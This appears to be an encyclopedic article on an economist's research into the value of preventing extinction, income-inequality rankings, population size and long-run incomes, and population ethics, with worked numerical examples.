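The total is $45,000 per life, most of it for capital. The returns on the capital must go to the people the nets save, since their wealth affects how many children they have. The money must also come from consumption rather than other investments, or the world's stock of capital would not grow.

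At this price, $100 pays for about 0.0022 of a life, which the authors treated as a permanent proportional increase in a population of 8 billion. Hilary Greaves, then the institute's director, and William MacAskill had estimated in 2021 that the future holds about 10^24 lives in expectation. The increase is therefore worth

0.0022 × 10^24 / (8 × 10^9) = 2.75 × 10^11 lives.

Greaves and MacAskill had estimated that $100 would return 300,000 lives if spent on detecting asteroids and 200 million if spent on preventing extinction through biosecurity. Bed nets with capital come out more than 1,000 times better than biosecurity.

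Alexandrie and Eden warned against taking this literally, because the Barro-Becker model would have to hold indefinitely, and cloning or mind uploading could change how people reproduce. They also conceded that the combined programme might be politically impractical. They argued only that measures other than preventing extinction can have large effects on long-run population, not that the programme was among the best uses of money.

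### Do governments spend so evenly?

Alexandrie and Eden disputed that preventing extinction is uniquely valuable, arguing that other measures may do as much good or more for the same money. Their paper does not imply that preventing extinction is less valuable than its advocates believe.

The ratio is a reliable guide only if governments have equalised returns across risks, and the bed net example suggests that they have not. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 of biosecurity spending lowers the chance of extinction by 2 in 10^16. At that rate, saving one current life from extinction costs about $60 million, compared with $5,000 to save a life with bed nets. Biosecurity also saves people from smaller pandemics, so the true gap is narrower, but governments that cared equally about everyone alive would not leave a gap nearly that large. The gap also explains why the example favours bed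 nets so heavily, when two measures with a ratio of 1 should be equally good.

The error could go either way. Governments may neglect poor people abroad, which would make bed nets a better buy than the ratio implies. They may also neglect extinction, since it has never happened and any one country that prevented it would mostly be benefiting others. In the earlier invented example, $1 billion lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in a million. If neglect has left cheap opportunities and the same money would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, preventing extinction is ten times better than preventing the smaller catastrophe, even if population never recovers.

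Most spending also affects catastrophes of several sizes. A network that detects new viruses reduces the risk of an ordinary epidemic, a pandemic that kills a third of humanity, and one that kills everyone. A donor therefore cannot pay to reduce only the risks near the 35% peak, and the network's value depends on an average over all the catastrophes it helps prevent. The same is true of money meant to prevent extinction. This overlap makes the differences between measures harder to establish, but it doesn't make preventing extinction the top priority again.

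### If resources run short again

The prediction of recovery depends mostly on the Malthusian model, which economists broadly regard as irrelevant to modern fertility. Industrialisation loosened the limits set by natural resources, and families became smaller as incomes rose. Fertility is now below replacement in many high- and middle-income countries.

Alexandrie and Eden saw two ways the limits could return. People who want large families may pass that trait on until resources again limit the population, though other researchers doubt that this would be enough to keep population growing. Artificial intelligence could also produce rapid growth in machine labour and capital, until energy or land runs short. They otherwise mentioned AI only in a list of possible causes of catastrophe, without estimating the risk. Eden did not bring up AI in the 2024 interview.

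They acknowledged in a footnote that even a small chance of such a future could rescue the long-run argument, because that future might contain most of the people. Suppose there is a 10% chance that resources limit population again, and that this future would have 1,000 times as many people as the alternative. It would then account for more than 99% of expected future lives. A catastrophe that halves today's population would do lasting damage only in the other, much smaller future, so the catastrophe's ratio would be about 0.01.

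The estimate of 10^24 lives makes this worry more serious. If 8 billion people at a time each live for 80 years, only about 10^17 people will live in the next billion years, so nearly all of the 10^24 lives must come from futures with vastly more people alive at once or futures that last far longer than Earth stays habitable. Natural limits seem most likely to matter in those futures, but the bed net calculation assumes they never matter.

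Other efforts could still rival extinction prevention in a Malthusian future. If humanity eventually spreads between galaxies, the number of galaxies it can reach will limit its population, and the expansion of the universe puts some of them permanently out of reach each year. Speeding up settlement would then raise the population permanently. Alexandrie and Eden calculated that the ratio for speeding up settlement could exceed 1, provided that governments already spend something on it. But each year of delay loses only 2 × 10^−8 % of the reachable universe, which is as bad as a 1 in 5 billion chance of extinction. Earlier studies have generally found preventing extinction to be much more cost-effective.

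## Zurich: ethical principles and population policy, since 2024

Eden joined the University of Zurich as a professor of economics on 1 July 2024, while on leave from Brandeis. On her website, she describes herself as a co-editor of the journal *Economics & Philosophy* and a co-organiser of the online seminar series Normative Economics and Economic Policy. She runs the series with Piacquadio, and its speakers have discussed subjects including the minimum wage, speeding fines and animal welfare.

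In her inaugural lecture in April 2025, she returned to the question of how much income a society should give up for a more equal distribution, which dated from her World Bank years. Her answer comes from a paper she began at Brandeis with Luis Mota Freitas of Northwestern University.

### Two principles and a train fare

Eden and Mota Freitas (2023), in *Income Anonymity*, asked what follows if a ranking of outcomes satisfies two principles:

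- Pareto: the usual principle, applied to prices as well as incomes. If everyone is indifferent to a change, the new situation is exactly as good as the old one.
- Income Anonymity: when everyone faces the same prices, it doesn't matter who has which income. Ann with 100 francs and Bob with 50 is exactly as good as Ann with 50 and Bob with 100.

The ranking must also be consistent. As Eden explained to Simpson, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then C can't be better than A.

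Each principle on its own allows many rankings. For example, a government could care only about total income, or mostly about the poorest, and still satisfy Income Anonymity. But Eden and Mota Freitas proved that when people have different tastes, at most one ranking satisfies both principles.

An invented example shows why. Ann always spends half her income on train travel, and Bob never takes the train. Each has 50 francs.

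1. Fares quadruple. In the standard model of Ann's tastes, she now needs 100 francs to be as well off as before, while Bob still needs 50. If they receive those incomes, neither is better or worse off, so by the Pareto principle the new situation is as good as the old one.
2. Ann and Bob swap incomes, so she has 50 and he has 100. By Income Anonymity, this is equally good.
3. Fares return to normal. Ann would now need only 25 francs to stay as well off as she was in step 2, and Bob would still need 100. By the Pareto principle, those incomes are equally good too.

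So 50 francs each must be exactly as good as 25 for Ann and 100 for Bob. A planner who cares only about total income would prefer the unequal pair, and one who cares mostly about the poor would prefer the equal pair, so each must reject at least one of the two principles. Both pairs have the same product, 2,500, and ranking incomes by their product is the same as ranking them by the sum of their logarithms.

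Wyler-Zerboni (2025) used the same incomes in a report on the lecture, *How much inequality should a society tolerate?*, but wrote that a society following Eden's principles would prefer 50 each. Under the logarithmic rule, the society would be indifferent between the two distributions, but it would prefer 50 each to 24 and 100.

### From spending surveys to redistribution

The logarithmic rule is a special case. In general, if any ranking satisfies both principles, it orders income distributions at current prices by

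W = Σ_i ∫ 1 / (c_1(m) − c_2(m)) dm, with each integral running from 1 to m_i.

Here m_i is person i's income, and c_1(m) and c_2(m) are the amounts of some good that two people with different tastes would buy at income m. An extra franc for someone with income m therefore has a weight of 1 divided by the gap between those amounts.

If two people each had an income of 20,000 francs, one might spend 6,000 on food and the other 4,000. With 40,000 each, they would spend 12,000 and 8,000. The gap doubles, so an extra franc counts half as much at the higher income. This proportional pattern gives the logarithmic rule. If the gap stayed the same at every income, a franc would count equally for everyone, and the government should maximise total income. Necessities make the ranking more averse to inequality. If everyone needs 20 francs to survive, an extra franc for Bob, who has 50, counts 2.7 times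 as much as one for Ann, who has 100, instead of twice as much.

Eden and Mota Freitas estimated these weights from 5,549 observations of single people in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey for 2021–22. The survey doesn't show what each person would buy at a different income, so they assumed that someone who spends more on a good than 75% of people with her income would do so at any income. They made 20 estimates, using five types of spending and four pairs of percentiles. Most were close to the logarithmic rule.

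They considered values of inequality aversion from 0.6 to 1.2 plausible, where 1 is the logarithmic rule, and the choice within that range still matters for policy. If one person has a tenth of another's income, an extra dollar for the poorer person counts about four times as much as one for the richer person at 0.6, and about 16 times as much at 1.2.

A government choosing a tax would combine these weights with evidence on how taxes affect work. Under the logarithmic rule, taking a franc from someone on 100,000 to help someone on 25,000 is worthwhile if more than 25 centimes reach the poorer person. In a follow-up project at the University of Zurich, *Guiding policymakers in choices that affect income inequality*, Eden is using spending data from a range of countries to estimate how much inequality aversion each country's ranking should reflect.

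### Is equal treatment of incomes neutral?

Eden and Mota Freitas gave two reasons for Income Anonymity. The practical reason is that governments can't measure who gets more out of an extra franc. The other comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that fairness concerns the resources devoted to each person's life, not how much that person enjoys them.

Either reason may justify the principle, but the principle isn't neutral between people with different needs. Suppose Bob is disabled and has to spend 30 francs on care. If he has 100 francs and Ann has 50, he has 70 left after paying for care. If they swap incomes, he has 20 left and Ann has 100. Under Income Anonymity, the two situations are equally good. Eden and Mota Freitas acknowledged that the principle is problematic when people have very different needs. Wyler-Zerboni described it as counting everyone's well-being equally,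 but that is a different principle, which could justify giving Bob more.

Incomes also don't show how long people work. If Ann and Bob earn the same wage but Ann works twice as many hours, she still counts as richer under Income Anonymity. Fleurbaey and François Maniquet have instead proposed no redistribution between people with the same earning opportunities. Eden and Mota Freitas left leisure out of their estimates, which they said is reasonable if working hours don't respond to pay. This assumption is awkward for tax design because much of the cost of redistribution comes from people working less.

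The two principles can also contradict each other. If Ann would buy more train travel than Bob when both are poor, but less when both are rich, steps like those in the example can imply that making both of them poorer is just as good. One such pair is enough to rule out any ranking that satisfies both principles, and Eden and Mota Freitas thought a large population would likely contain one. They defended the formula as an approximation because their 20 estimates were surprisingly similar.

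Eden told Le Goff that the right way to evaluate redistribution is "a matter of math, not opinion". This is true of deriving the formula from the principles, but accepting Income Anonymity is still an ethical judgement. For a real population, the exact ranking probably doesn't exist. Eden has said that even such a failure can be useful, because policymakers then have to decide which principle to relax.

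### If ethics mirrors opinion

The formula leaves out people's views on redistribution. In *The Ethical Mirror*, Eden and Piacquadio (2025) considered preferences that include views about how strangers should fare. They showed that, with such preferences, any social ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle must closely reflect people's ethical views. In particular, people's aversion to inequality among strangers tightly limits how averse to inequality the ranking can be.

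Even weak concern for others can rule out ranking outcomes by total income. Suppose 1,000 people each care about a poor stranger just enough to give up 1 franc if the stranger gets 500. Everyone supports the programme, including the stranger, so it is an improvement under the Pareto principle, even though total income falls by 500 francs.

Eden and Piacquadio also found a new justification for paternalism. If people are paternalistic about each other's choices, the social ranking has to be paternalistic too. In her work on discounting, Eden had used the Pareto principle to argue against overruling people's choices about their own lives, but the same principle can support interference when people also have preferences about other people's lives.

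She called the result uncomfortable because, she told Le Goff, it makes morality depend on "whatever people happen to believe is right", and people have believed that slavery was acceptable and homosexuality a sin. One way to avoid this is to apply the Pareto principle only to people's preferences about their own lives, as the redistribution formula does. Prejudice against others then has no influence, but a government may have to reject a programme that everybody supports.

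### Rights and procedures

Eden said that this paradox made her question the foundations of normative economics. In July 2025, Eden (2025), in *Exploring the ethics of population and individual rights*, named three unresolved questions:

- How should we weigh population size against individual welfare?
- Should policymakers put their constituents ahead of people elsewhere?
- How can collective decisions make room for individual autonomy?

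Eden used the Swiss government as her example when discussing constituents. If everyone matters equally, the government should give foreigners' interests the same weight as those of people in Switzerland. But policymakers may have special duties to the people they represent, as parents do to their own children.

To illustrate autonomy, Eden imagined someone from a very religious family who wants to live a secular life. The decision belongs to that person, even though the family would be so upset that staying religious might seem better overall. She argued that traditional welfare economics does not clearly distinguish the best option from the one that should be chosen. She attributed the lack of progress mainly to neglect, because economists have long relied on utilitarianism, which judges policies by the total well-being they produce.

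The Swiss National Science Foundation awarded Eden CHF 782,282 for *Non-Consequentialist Approaches to Normative Economics*, a four-year project starting in 2026 (UBS Center, 2026). The project aims to develop methods of policy analysis that can take account of individual rights, fair procedures and transparency. Eden attributes economists' preference for consequentialism to "a historical path of least resistance, not a philosophical consensus".

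Adding fairness to the usual framework is difficult. Sher (2021) explained in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* that if two outcomes satisfy everyone's preferences equally well, a ranking that respects Pareto indifference must treat them as equally good. It can't favour an outcome of a fair procedure over an outcome of a rigged one unless people's preferences already reflect the difference. A non-consequentialist framework could treat the procedure as important in itself, but it would also have to deal with the circular choices that Eden described in 2023.

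### Would a larger population be richer?

In *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc (2024) weighed the effect of population on innovation, which the extinction paper had left out, against the strain it puts on natural resources. They assumed that world population will peak, decline and eventually stabilise, and asked whether people would be richer if it stabilised at a higher level.

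In their model, output depends on labour, capital, natural resources and technology. The supply of natural resources is fixed, so a larger population has less per person. But more people also produce more ideas, which everyone can use. New ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and some old ones fall out of use, so technology settles at a level that depends on population. If capital per worker stays the same, the percentage change in income per person from a 1% larger population is

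λ/β − φ_E ≈ 0.3 − 0.03 = 0.27.

λ measures how much research increases with population, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and φ_E is the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources. A 10% larger population would therefore be about 2.6% richer per person.

The gap between the two effects is large. Estimates of λ/β from American data range from 0.2 to 0.5, while the resource share has stayed below 5% for half a century, even though world population doubled. The share would have to rise about tenfold to reverse the result. Halving the use of natural resources relative to labour and capital would cause such a rise only if other inputs were very poor substitutes for them, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.21, compared with 1 in the main model.

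Eden and Kuruc left out climate change, partly because population changes too slowly to have much effect on it. They also assumed that population size doesn't affect whether humanity learns to use resources sustainably. If a larger population made environmental collapse more likely, the gain in income could disappear.

Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, raised a different doubt. A larger population produces ideas faster, but people are also born faster. If both rates double, people alive in a given year would be richer, but the ten-billionth person from now, like every other person in the sequence, might just be born earlier, with the same standard of living as if the rates had not changed.

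Eden and Kuruc circulated a first version of their paper in August 2023. A version titled *Would a larger population increase long-run incomes?* is under revision for the *Review of Economic Dynamics*, where Eden is an associate editor.

### What numbers and well-being leave out

Even if a larger population would raise incomes, governments should not necessarily encourage births. In December 2025, Eden won a grant to study this question and was listed in the European Research Council's *ERC Consolidator Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators* (2025). Simpson reported that just over 11% of the 3,121 proposals succeeded. The project, *Non-Utilitarian Perspectives on Population Policy*, will receive €1,993,568 over five years from 2026, according to the UBS Center's *ERC Grants for research on land markets and population policy* (2026).

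Eden plans to add three considerations to a standard economic model in which people choose how many children to have. Her abstract appears in *Population policies for future generations*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

One is a government's special obligation to people alive now. Suppose a policy lowers the well-being of each of 10 million living people by 1 unit and leads to 1 million extra lives with 50 units each. Total well-being rises by 40 million units, but a government that gives living people more than five times the weight of future people would reject the policy.

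Another principle is reproductive autonomy. If people have a right to decide how many children to have, any interference needs a justification. Compulsion would clearly violate that right, but child benefits are harder to judge because they give parents more options at other taxpayers' expense.

The last is the value of human achievements. Children are expensive to raise, so a government that pushes hard for more births may have to divert resources from science or cultural heritage. For science, Eden's work with Kuruc suggests that this loss could be temporary, since some of those children would grow up to produce ideas.

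Population ethics has mostly recognised only two values, the number of people and their quality of life. Describing the project, Simpson notes that many people find meaning in their roles in families, communities, institutions and social movements, not in a sum of well-being.

A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, could reply that the sum already includes most of this. People who lose their place in a community usually have worse lives, and so do people whom a government pressures into having children, so adding these losses separately would count them twice. This is a good answer when the loss makes somebody's life worse. But if a language dies out and the last speakers' grandchildren are just as happy speaking another, total well-being hasn't changed, though many people would think something valuable had been lost. Rights are a harder problem for the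 total utilitarian, who would have no objection in principle to forcing couples to have children if it raised total well-being.

The total utilitarian has a stronger reply on consistency. Eden and Piacquadio (2026), in *NE&EP webinar on Monday 30th*, announced that Eden would present a new paper on 30 March 2026, *Person-Affecting Population Ethics: Guidelines for Macroeconomic Policy*. On a person-affecting view, roughly speaking, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. The simplest version compares only the people who exist in both outcomes, and it can go round in a circle, a problem that *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) illustrates with an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin. Three invented outcomes have the same effect:

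| Outcome | Ann's well-being | Bob's well-being | Cara's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | never exists |
| Y | never exists | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | never exists | 1 |

Bob is the only person in both X and Y, and he is better off in X. Cara is better off in Y than in Z, and Ann is better off in Z than in X. So X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X. A total utilitarian avoids the circle, because welfare adds up to 3 in each outcome, so all three are equally good.
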